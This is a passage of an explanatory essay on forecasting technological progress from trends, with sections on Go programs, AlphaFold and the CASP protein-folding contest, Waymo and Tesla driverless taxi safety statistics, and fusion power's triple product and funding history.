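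The comparison somewhat overstates AlphaGo's advantage because it left out the newest rivals. Facebook's darkforest, which also used neural networks, had gained two or three dan in a few months. By late 2016 an improved Zen had won a game against Cho Chikun without a handicap, and in July 2017 it won both its even games against another 9-dan professional, Chou Chun-Hsun. That was almost exactly when the 2012 trend implied Zen would reach that level. But by then Zen's developers had a company's backing and could read about AlphaGo's methods, so nobody can tell how soon they would have reached it without that help.

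### The blind contest in protein folding

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. Since 1994, researchers have tested how well they can predict the shape in CASP, a contest held every two years.

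The organizers of CASP give each group the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Independent assessors then compare the groups' predictions with the shapes that experimenters have found, without knowing who made which prediction. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe the 2018 round, in which 98 research groups submitted more than 57,000 predictions. The hardest proteins are in a category called free modeling, where no protein of known shape has a similar enough sequence to serve as a template.

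The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (a ten-billionth of a meter, about the size of an atom, is one ångström). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 30% are within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8, the score is 60. A random guess gets between 20 and 30. A score above about 50 means the overall fold is right, and a score above about 75 means many of the atomic details are too.

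By this measure, early contests brought rapid gains from a very low start, and then progress nearly stopped. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed that year, describes roughly ten years of almost complete stagnation before 2012. A forecaster extending that trend would have concluded that nobody would solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

### The component that moved first

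CASP also scores parts of the problem separately, including contact prediction. Two amino acids far apart on the chain are in contact if they end up within 8 ångströms in the folded protein. When one mutates, the other often has to change to keep the fit. Researchers can therefore look for contacts by comparing versions of the same protein from many species and finding positions that change together. With enough correct contacts, a program can work out the protein's shape.

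For years, only about 20% of the best groups' most confident contact predictions were correct, so a folding program that used them had to satisfy about four false constraints for every true one. The main problem was that if amino acid A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Statistical methods that considered all pairs at once could separate the direct links from the indirect ones. They brought a small improvement in 2014 and a very large one in 2016. In 2018, deep neural networks that treat the table of contacts as an image brought another.

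| Contest | Precision of the best contact predictions | Predictions of the whole shape |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2012 | About 20% | Nearly flat for about ten years |
| 2014 | Slightly higher | First small gain on the hardest proteins |
| 2016 | 47% | Substantial gain on the hardest proteins |
| 2018 | 70% | Best models score above 60 even on the hardest proteins |
| 2020 | | AlphaFold 2 has a median score of 92.4 |

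The score for the whole shape is a headline measure, which tracks the capability people want. Contact precision is a component measure, which tracks something the capability depends on. A component measure can improve for years while the headline measure does not. After a knee operation, for example, a patient may be unable to walk across the room for weeks, even though the knee bends a little further every day. The distance walked, the headline measure, stays at zero during those weeks, so the physiotherapist monitors the angle of the knee, which is the component measure.

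The headline measure in protein folding had moved somewhat before 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who look at proteins of every difficulty, saw very limited overall improvement in most of the recent contests. AlQuraishi finds that, in the free modeling category alone, the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as the one that made headlines in 2018. The earlier gain got little attention because academic groups had made it from a lower starting point. So the component gave at most a few years' more warning than a careful reading of the headline measure would have.

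### AlQuraishi's forecast

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, and came first in free modeling. AlphaFold predicted how far apart pairs of amino acids were, which is more informative than whether they touch, and then looked for a shape that fitted all the distances. AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold had made about as much progress as 1.8 contests would bring at the average rate since 2012. The second-best group had made almost exactly one contest's worth.

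He then wrote that if the new trend continued, people might call the problem solved for the overall fold "perhaps in two CASPs", or four years, at an average score of about 85. He hedged this heavily, saying that there was no real reason to think the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and that new protein structures to learn from were not appearing at an increasing rate. He also suspected that others were leaving the conference too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

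At the next contest, in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a thoroughly redesigned program, reached a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins. Only five of its predictions scored below 70. The proteins were harder than in the previous few contests, so easier proteins cannot explain the result.

Some readers praised AlQuraishi for having predicted this, but he firmly denied it. He explains in AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, that his four-year forecast was for getting the overall fold right. He had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins, with the details also right, until the late 2020s. He was off by about two years on the first threshold and by most of a decade on the second. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of about 80. His forecast fit the other groups quite well. He had expected a typical error of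 4 ångströms by 2022, and in 2020 the next-best group was roughly on course for that, while AlphaFold 2 had already reached 1.6.

CASP's organizers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. AlQuraishi agreed, in the sense that AlphaFold 2 could predict the most stable shape of an ordinary single chain to reasonable accuracy more than 90% of the time, provided it had related sequences to compare. In 2020 it could not handle several proteins that fold together into a complex, or proteins whose shape depends on a metal atom or another helper molecule. It also did not predict the different shapes that one protein can switch between. AlQuraishi thought most of these had become engineering problems, hard but with a visible path to a solution, and later versions of AlphaFold do predict complexes. "Protein folding" originally meant the process by which a protein moves from a loose chain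 to its final shape. How that happens remained an open scientific question, which he thought could take 5 years or 100 to answer.

### Whether anyone could have known

The fair test is what a forecaster could have concluded from the evidence at the time, because it is easy to pick out the measure that mattered in hindsight.

Go passes this test fairly well. The rate of one stone a year was public in 2012, the distance to the top was known to within a stone or two, and people wrote down forecasts that came close. Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, expected a program of world champion strength within about ten years, which was very nearly right. He also wrongly thought Monte Carlo methods would play no significant part, so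 an accurate date does not show that the forecaster understood how the result would be achieved. Brundage gathered several of these examples after AlphaGo's first victory, when people wanted to mention the successful forecasts. The optimists of 1997 had been wrong often enough to tempt Tromp into his bet.

The answer also depends on the year. In 2012, extrapolating the headline measure gave arrival within about five years. By early 2015, results against professionals had been flat for three years, but one component, move selection, had begun to improve. In December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network to choose moves by imitating professional games. Without searching ahead, it beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 86% of games. GNU Go was far weaker than Zen, so this did not change the headline measure, but Go programs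 had always lacked good judgment about which moves deserve attention. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui ten months later.

With protein folding, the danger of hindsight is greater because CASP tracks so many things, including the refinement of rough models, the modeling of loops and estimates of accuracy. Suppose there are ten such measures, and each has an independent 10% chance of jumping in a given contest for reasons that don't lead to further progress. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A forecaster who treats any jump as a promising sign would therefore be misled in most contests.

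This objection doesn't apply to contact prediction, because researchers had identified it as important in advance. They had been trying to predict contacts for a quarter of a century because reliable contacts would give them the protein's shape. A forecaster in 2016 could already tell that this component mattered, and only had to notice that its accuracy had more than doubled after many years at about 20%.

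That would have justified a higher estimate but not a confident one. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave a 10% chance that someone would solve the single-chain problem by 2020, and thought such a leap in contact precision four times as likely if a solution was that close as if it was not. Bayes' rule then turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. Even AlQuraishi, who knew the component measure intimately and had two more years of evidence, did not expect accurate details until the late 2020s. Specialists could infer from the component measure that the long stagnation was over, but not when the problem would be solved.

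The pessimists in both fields made a similar and understandable mistake. One of the players who answered Althöfer in 2012 wrote that programs would need a new approach to reach solid professional strength. Levinovitz's article suggested that another breakthrough on the scale of Monte Carlo tree search might be necessary. AlQuraishi made the same point about proteins in 2018. All three were right that new ideas were needed, since AlphaGo's neural networks were new to top-level Go and AlphaFold 2 replaced most of the first AlphaFold's design. But knowing that a new idea is needed does little to help a forecaster estimate how long it will take to arrive, unless the forecaster also has some idea of how often such ideas appear.

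Monte Carlo tree search transformed Go programs in 2006. Someone in 2014 who thought an idea that important arrived about once a decade, with a 10% chance each year, should have given a 41% chance of another within five years. Recent progress in image recognition with neural networks was a reason to go higher, because a Go board, like a table of protein contacts, can be treated as an image. This evidence was not conclusive, since many methods that succeed in one field fail in the next. But a forecaster who looked only at Go programs, or only at CASP scores, would have missed that the new idea was coming from image recognition.

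## Driverless taxis: a demonstration is not yet a dependable service

AlphaGo's one match victory over Lee Sedol was enough to show that a program could beat a champion. A driverless taxi service has to complete millions of similar trips and almost never hurt anyone, so one successful drive is much weaker evidence that the service will be dependable. Many people who watched impressive drives in the 2010s wrongly expected taxis within a few years, while some others wrongly expected none until the 2030s.

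### Three claims with very different dates

"Driverless taxis work" can mean that a car can complete a drive with nobody at the wheel, that it can do so as safely as a human driver across ordinary conditions, or that a company can run such cars widely at a profit.

In October 2015 a prototype from Google's self-driving project carried Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. The project became a company, Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

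Good evidence on safety did not arrive until about 2024. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles, too short a distance to establish much. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study from 2024 that covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. But the results don't yet cover all ordinary driving conditions. Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, and according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of the ten cities where Waymo was running or planning a service at the start of 2026 gets much snow. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo opened in Denver that September, so its first snowy winter has only just begun.

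Waymo has not shown a profit. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results in a division that also includes some smaller ventures. That division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of p per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians reject a value of p with 95% confidence if it would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where e^(−pn) = 0.05, which makes pn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after n miles without a failure:

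95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A faultless 30-mile demonstration rules out only cars that fail more often than about once in ten miles. It would look the same whether the car was ready for service or would crash every week. The builders also usually choose the route, weather and day.

The table applies the rule to three kinds of failure. The crash rate, from Smart Cities Dive, is for human drivers in four cities where Waymo operates. The serious-injury rate is the human benchmark Waymo uses, and the death rate is an American average from 2013.

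| Failure | Human rate | Miles without a failure needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the police | 4.06 per million miles | 0.74 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the same figure of 275 million miles in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. The same correction explains why Waymo's first million miles proved so little. With two reportable collisions, the observed rate was only about half the human rate, but the upper bound was 6.3 per million miles, well above the human rate.

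The rule also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, and it pools the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but it doesn't guarantee that the newest version is as good as the average of the old ones.

### Why the last failures take so long

Suppose a car cannot handle ten kinds of situation that each come up once in 1,000 miles, 100 kinds that each come up once in 100,000 miles, and 1,000 kinds that each come up once in 10 million miles. Altogether it fails about once in 90 miles. After its engineers fix the ten common kinds, it fails about once in 900 miles. Cutting the failure rate tenfold again takes 100 fixes, for situations that are each a hundred times rarer, and the next tenfold cut takes a thousand.

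The engineers must also encounter a situation before they can learn from it. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year would encounter each of the rarest kinds about once a decade. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo reported doing by the time it had driven 170 million miles, would encounter each of them every two or three weeks. A large service therefore improves in ways that a small test program cannot, but engineers must first make the car safe enough to run a large service.

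The example is too pessimistic if one improvement fixes many kinds of failure, as better neural network training may. Progress has been steady rather than sudden. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American driverless vehicles had about 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. At that pace, cutting the rate tenfold would take about four years, and it may take longer because software cannot stop other drivers from hitting a stationary taxi.

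Waymo avoided part of the problem by having its cars request guidance from a person in a remote office when they detect a situation they can't resolve. The cars therefore don't need to handle every rare situation on their own. Many early forecasters overlooked this possibility.

Remote help works badly when many cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm first. Brooks describes how the requests piled up faster than the staff could answer them and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent, so millions of miles driven on days with normal electricity provided almost no evidence about how the service would perform in a power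 cut.

### What people forecast

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars and other technologies. He has promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He also keeps a list of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true.

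| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015: hopes that his son, aged 11, will not need a driving license in four and a half years | The first public service opened in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride service in 2021 | Never launched. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
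| Brooks, 2018: a taxi that collects and drops people anywhere in part of a major city no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started in 2025 with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each |
| Musk, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | A month later he spoke only of doubling the fleet, to about 60 |
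| Waymo, February 2026: more than 20 additional cities during 2026 | 15 American cities in all by the end of October |

The people with something to sell were too optimistic, usually by at least several years. Brooks did much better, but he was too pessimistic about San Francisco. He was too pessimistic again in January 2026, when he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service and was years away from deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) reports that by early November Tesla was carrying passengers in seven cities without a monitor in the car. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was running in Austin and Dallas by December.

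### A definition that is hard to satisfy

Brooks does not accept that San Francisco proved him wrong. When he made his predictions, he says, everyone took "self-driving" to mean that the car would go where it was told with no further human input. Waymo's cars call on remote staff, and the company pays gig workers about $20 for tasks like closing a door a passenger left open. He put cases like this under "hemming and hawing", his category for things that look like what he said would take much longer but are not what companies had promised.

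This makes his forecasts very difficult to refute. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives before the predicted date. Under his definition, a service that calls a person for help once in a thousand rides has still not arrived, even though hardly any passenger would notice the difference. Waymo answers that its remote staff give the car information about unusual situations, and that an independent audit found the system autonomous by the industry's standards.

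The strict definition is a fair way to grade the executives, because many of them promised a car that needed no one. The amount of remote help also affects whether the business can make a profit, because remote staff cost money and saving the cost of a driver was a large part of the reason for building driverless taxis. But the definition is too strict for judging whether people can get around San Francisco without a human driver.

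In mid-2026 Brooks moved some way towards his critics. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services with remote operators when judging his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach fifty major American cities before 2028. He declared the prediction safe eighteen months early, reasoning that Waymo would double to ten cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. By the end of October Waymo was already in fifteen cities, so it would have to slightly more than triple to reach fifty. That still looks unlikely, but much less so than fivefold growth.

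### The services in late 2026

Hong reports that Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. Using state regulator data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June, and more than 300 million by late October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

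Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison.

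The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure is based on only 555,000 miles.

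Some of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from empty cars, which have no passengers to hurt. Jang compared the more severe crashes of driverless cars from all operators with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed are also down by 82%. This shows that the cars have fewer hard impacts as well as fewer people to injure.

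Judging by the Californian data, the cars seem to need remote help much less often than every few miles, which is how often people believed they needed it, as Brooks wrote in January. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, or one every 25 rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is still moving.

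Tesla's service is much younger. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the service had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July 2026 and more than a million by September 3. In December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not tell whether that included miles with a monitor. A million miles without a reportable crash would be just enough to show that Tesla matches human drivers on such crashes. Showing the same for serious injuries would take 14 million miles without one, so Tesla could not yet do that even if all ten million miles were driven without a monitor.

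### Whether a trend would have given the date

California makes companies report how often a safety driver takes over from the car during tests. Google's project reported one takeover per 1,244 miles in 2015 and one per 5,128 miles in 2016, a fourfold improvement in a year. Human drivers in the cities IIHS studied have a reportable crash about once in 250,000 miles. Someone who treated that distance as the threshold for takeovers and extended the trend would have expected the cars to reach it in autumn 2019, close to what optimists were predicting.

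The improvement then slowed, as expected if each further cut in failures is harder than the last. Waymo reported one takeover per 29,945 miles in 2020, less than a sixfold gain in four years. At that rate the cars would have reached the human level of 250,000 miles in autumn 2025. But most takeovers prevent an awkward moment, not a crash. If only one in ten prevented a crash, the cars had already reached the human level in 2020. So in 2020 the trend pointed to a date between 2020 and 2025, a range that includes the date when Waymo's San Francisco service began to look complete. The forecast was useful, but nobody could have narrowed it without knowing how many takeovers prevented crashes. Remote assistance today is far more frequent than takeovers were in 2020, but this doesn't mean the cars have become worse, because a car asking for advice is a different event from a driver grabbing the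 wheel.

Miles driven were a poor guide to when the service would start, because before 2020 nearly all of them had a safety driver on board and mostly reflected how much testing a company chose to pay for. They have also been a poor guide to its growth. Driverless miles went from one million in early 2023 to 100 million in July 2025. At the same growth rate, they would have reached about a billion by October 2026, more than three times the actual figure. Growth in rides also slowed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and said they could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 the actual number was a little over 400,000. Fast growth is easy to sustain from a tiny base, but it becomes harder once it requires thousands of new cars and permission from new cities.

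### What the missing service was worth as evidence

In 2016, the absence of regular driverless rides was strong evidence against a wide service within five years. A company on course to run taxis in ten cities by 2021 would very probably have been carrying some passengers without a driver already, because it had to find rare failures and then drive millions of miles to show that it had fixed them. Suppose someone gave such a service a 20% chance, and thought there was a 10% chance of seeing no regular driverless rides in 2016 if the service was coming and a 95% chance if it was not. Seeing none should then have lowered their estimate from 20% to 2.6%. Mahan's ride did little to change this, because it was a single trip, which a company could arrange long before it could offer a service.

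By the end of 2020, the absence of driverless taxis in San Francisco was much weaker evidence of how far off they were, because there would have been none whether they were four years away or forty. A small public service somewhere easier to drive was a better sign, and one had opened near Phoenix that October. Such services do not always grow. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was the first to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco, but it suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed it a year later. In 2020, a forecaster might have given San Francisco a 20% chance of a lasting service within five years, and thought a small service would appear elsewhere first in 90% of the cases where that happened and 30% of the cases where it did not. Musk's million robotaxis failed to appear that year, but the opening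 near Phoenix should still have raised the forecaster's estimate for San Francisco to 43%.

Today the missing capability is a profitable service, but losses alone are weak evidence against one. A company that is opening in a new city every month or so will probably lose money even if it is about to succeed. If it has a 20% chance of making a profit within three years, and would be losing money now in 80% of the cases where it does and 95% of the cases where it does not, the losses lower that chance only to 17%. The costs behind the losses are more informative, and they did not improve in California in the third quarter of 2026. Remote assistance stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, while the share of miles with no passenger rose from 41% to 48%. Hubbard thinks Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas, in which case the share of empty miles should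 fall again as those areas open.

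## Fusion power: steady progress on one measure and no power plant

No fusion machine has ever produced more electricity than it used, although physicists have worked on fusion power since about 1950. Waymo's cars were further along when they were carrying passengers without a driver, years before anyone could show that they were safe. But for several decades, the measure that fusion physicists watched most closely improved about as fast as computer chips did. Supporters cite that improvement, while skeptics reply that nobody has built a fusion power plant.

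### The triple product and energy gain

A fusion reactor makes light atomic nuclei merge, which releases energy. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other and merge only if they collide at enormous speed, so most reactor designs heat the fuel to over 100 million degrees. The fuel must also be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it must keep its heat long enough for the reactions to repay the energy spent on heating it. A bonfire of damp wood similarly catches only if the flame is hot, the logs lie close together and the wind doesn't carry the heat away. Physicists multiply the three quantities:

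triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

The confinement time is roughly how long the fuel takes to lose its heat.

A high triple product matters because it allows a high energy gain, a term with several meanings. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, define scientific gain as the fusion energy released divided by the energy supplied to heat the fuel. At a scientific gain of 1, known as breakeven, a power plant would still run at a heavy loss, because its heating equipment wastes electricity and its turbines turn only about 40% of the heat into electricity. The electricity left over to sell is:

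electricity sold ÷ electricity used for heating = a × b × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

Here a is the share of heat that becomes electricity, and b is the heating equipment's output as a share of the electricity it uses. For machines that hold the fuel with magnets, Wurzel and Hsu give typical values of 0.4 and 0.7, so a plant has no electricity to sell until its scientific gain passes about 2.6. Lasers turn only about a tenth of their electricity into light, which raises that figure to 24. A practical plant needs much more, probably at least 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers.

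The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, is the only machine to have passed a scientific gain of 1. In December 2022 it released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, about one and a half times the laser energy that reached the target. But TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) puts the electricity the lasers consumed at about 422 megajoules, so the fusion energy was less than 1% of the electricity used.

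### How the curve rose and stalled

Early fusion machines lost heat far faster than theory predicted, as Brian Potter recounts in *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the fuel. Western physicists doubted the results until a British team brought its own laser thermometer to the Soviet Union and confirmed the reported temperatures in 1969. Laboratories around the world then built tokamaks.

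The table's data come from Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), which updates their earlier paper. The unit combines particles per cubic meter, seconds and kiloelectronvolts (keV), a measure of temperature. One keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

| Year | Machine | Triple product | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9 × 10¹⁴ | |
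| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 years |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | about 9 years |
| 2027 (projected) | SPARC, United States | about 6 × 10²¹ | |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ | |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months on average. Most of the doublings came in the first nine years, and no tokamak has beaten the 1995 record since. A forecaster in 1995 who extended the average rate since 1969 would have expected a tokamak to reach ITER's projected level in 2000. One who allowed for the slowdown by using the rate since 1978 would have expected it in 2006. Both forecasts would have been at least twenty years too early.

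Extrapolation assumes, among other things, that inputs will keep growing, and here that assumption failed. Larger tokamaks hold their heat better. By one rule of thumb, doubling the radius quadruples the confinement time. Each further gain therefore needed a bigger machine, and according to Wurzel and Hsu, people commonly blame the slowdown near breakeven on the extreme cost of the next step. NIF cost $3.5 billion by an official estimate, and ITER will cost more than $25 billion.

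The triple product is also an imperfect guide to gain. Builders can trade density against confinement time, but a high value of either cannot make up for fuel that is too cold. MagLIF, an American experiment that crushes its fuel inside a metal cylinder, has passed 10²¹, above the tokamak record. But its fuel was only at 2.6 keV, and a tokamak would aim for about 20 keV. TFTR set its record with unusually hot fuel, yet its scientific gain was only about 0.3. JET reached a gain of about 0.7 in 1997 without setting a triple product record. At NIF, the triple product even falls as results improve, because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner.

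### Whether doubling every two years is fast

Supporters of fusion often plot the triple product on the same graph as Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The two lines rise at similar rates, which suggests that fusion has been one of the fastest-improving technologies.

Potter thinks this comparison is misleading because chips already worked and were getting better, whereas fusion reactors did not work at all. A boat that sinks after twenty seconds is no more use for crossing a lake than one that sinks after ten. He instead compares fusion with other technologies from when they barely worked.

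| Technology | Improvement | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's light bulb, 1879–1880 | From 14.5 hours of light to nearly 1,400 | 2 months |
| Marconi's radio, 1894–1901 | From a range of 30 feet to 2,100 miles | 4½ months |
| Fission reactors, 1942–1954 | From half a watt to 10 million watts | 6 months |
| Tokamaks, 1969–1995 | About 40,000-fold in the triple product | 20 months |

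All three of Potter's comparisons are famous successes. He says slow examples are missing because backers rarely pay for decades of work on something useless, so slow technologies are usually abandoned. On this view, fusion is odd because governments kept funding it. Potter also concedes that Marconi could rely on decades of research into electricity, while fusion researchers had to work out how extremely hot gases behave as they went along.

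A slow rate matters more when there is further to go. In 1969 the best tokamak's triple product was 370,000 times smaller than the one physicists now project for ITER, and closing that gap by doubling every two years would have taken 37 years. By 1995 the gap was only a factor of nine, which a little over three doublings would have closed. Potter's argument is therefore strong for 1969 but much weaker for 1995.

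His argument still applies to the parts of a power plant that the triple product does not measure. A reactor has to make its own tritium, which decays too quickly to be common in nature, and researchers have done this only under laboratory conditions. Its inner wall has to survive years of intense heat and radiation. In these areas, fusion is still at the stage where doubling performance achieves little.

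Potter thinks at least one company will probably build a working reactor, but he is less sure that anyone will want it. Most designs use the heat from fusion to boil water and drive a turbine, as a gas plant does, and the equipment for making that heat may always cost more than a gas burner or a field of solar panels.

### The receding date

In 1951 the physicist Lyman Spitzer proposed a series of machines that would show within about four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he expected a prototype reactor to be running within a decade. This was a reasonable guess at the time, since the first fission reactor had started up four years after the discovery of nuclear fission.

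Peter Turchi has worked on fusion and related physics for 60 years. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Turchi (2022) recalls that when the research was 10 years old, people said a reactor was 10 years away. After 20 years they said it was 20 years away, and after 30 years they said it was 30 years away.

Laplace's rule of succession gives almost exactly these dates. After ten years of failure, for example, it gives an even chance of success within the next eleven. An honest forecaster who knew only how long people had been trying would therefore keep moving the date back. The receding date doesn't show that the goal is impossible, but it does suggest that the physicists' expert knowledge added very little to their forecasts, since the rule gives nearly the same dates from the number of failed years alone.

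The long wait is not very surprising under Laplace's rule. After the first ten years, the rule would have given a 14% chance of another 65 years of failure. Today, after about 75 years, it gives a 4% chance of a power plant within three years and 12% within ten. Turchi notes that engineers used to tell the same 30-year joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He thinks it helped that engineers could build and test a new rocket engine quickly, which the size and cost of fusion machines may rule out.

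### Whether unfunded years count as failures

Many fusion researchers reject this way of counting because they think hardly anyone was really trying for much of that time. In 1976 American planners set out several programs with different budgets. The most generous, Logic V, would have produced a demonstration power plant in 1990, and the cheaper Logic II would have done so in 2005. The planners also described a path with flat spending, now called "fusion never" because it included no plan to build the necessary test reactors.

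American fusion spending peaked in 1984 at $468.5 million, and according to Potter it has since stayed below the "fusion never" level. In 1980 Congress called for a demonstration reactor by 2000, but it never provided the money. The government mothballed one large machine the day after workers finished building it, and canceled it in 1986 without running an experiment. It also canceled three successive designs for a machine to follow TFTR.

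The planners' dates therefore cannot count as failed predictions, since they depended on budgets that never came. If a builder promises a house in a year for $300,000 and the customer pays $50,000, we can't judge the builder's estimate from the empty plot. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the program was "funded at a sub-critical level" and stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough, not because the physics was impossible.

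He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the projects that did get money ran late or fell short. The government funded TFTR, the first machine in the planned sequence, which was designed to reach breakeven but got less than a third of the way. NIF opened in 2009, seven years late and at nearly twice the planned cost, and took another thirteen years to pass breakeven. ITER missed the 2016 start-up date that its partners expected in 2006. Generous budgets after 1976 would probably have brought a power plant closer, but these projects give little reason to think it would have arrived in 1990.

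Leaving out Paz-Soldan's twenty years of stagnation changes the forecast only a little. It shortens the run of failures from 75 years to 55, which by Laplace's rule raises the chance of success within ten years from 12% to 15%. Whether people are now trying harder matters more. If each of the next ten years is also worth two typical past years, the chance rises to 26%. The case for optimism therefore depends less on old budget cuts than on evidence that current money is buying serious attempts.

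Funding for fusion has grown. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) reports an industry survey in which 56 companies had raised $14.2 billion, including a record $4.5 billion in the past year.

### Why the missing plant says a lot about the next few years

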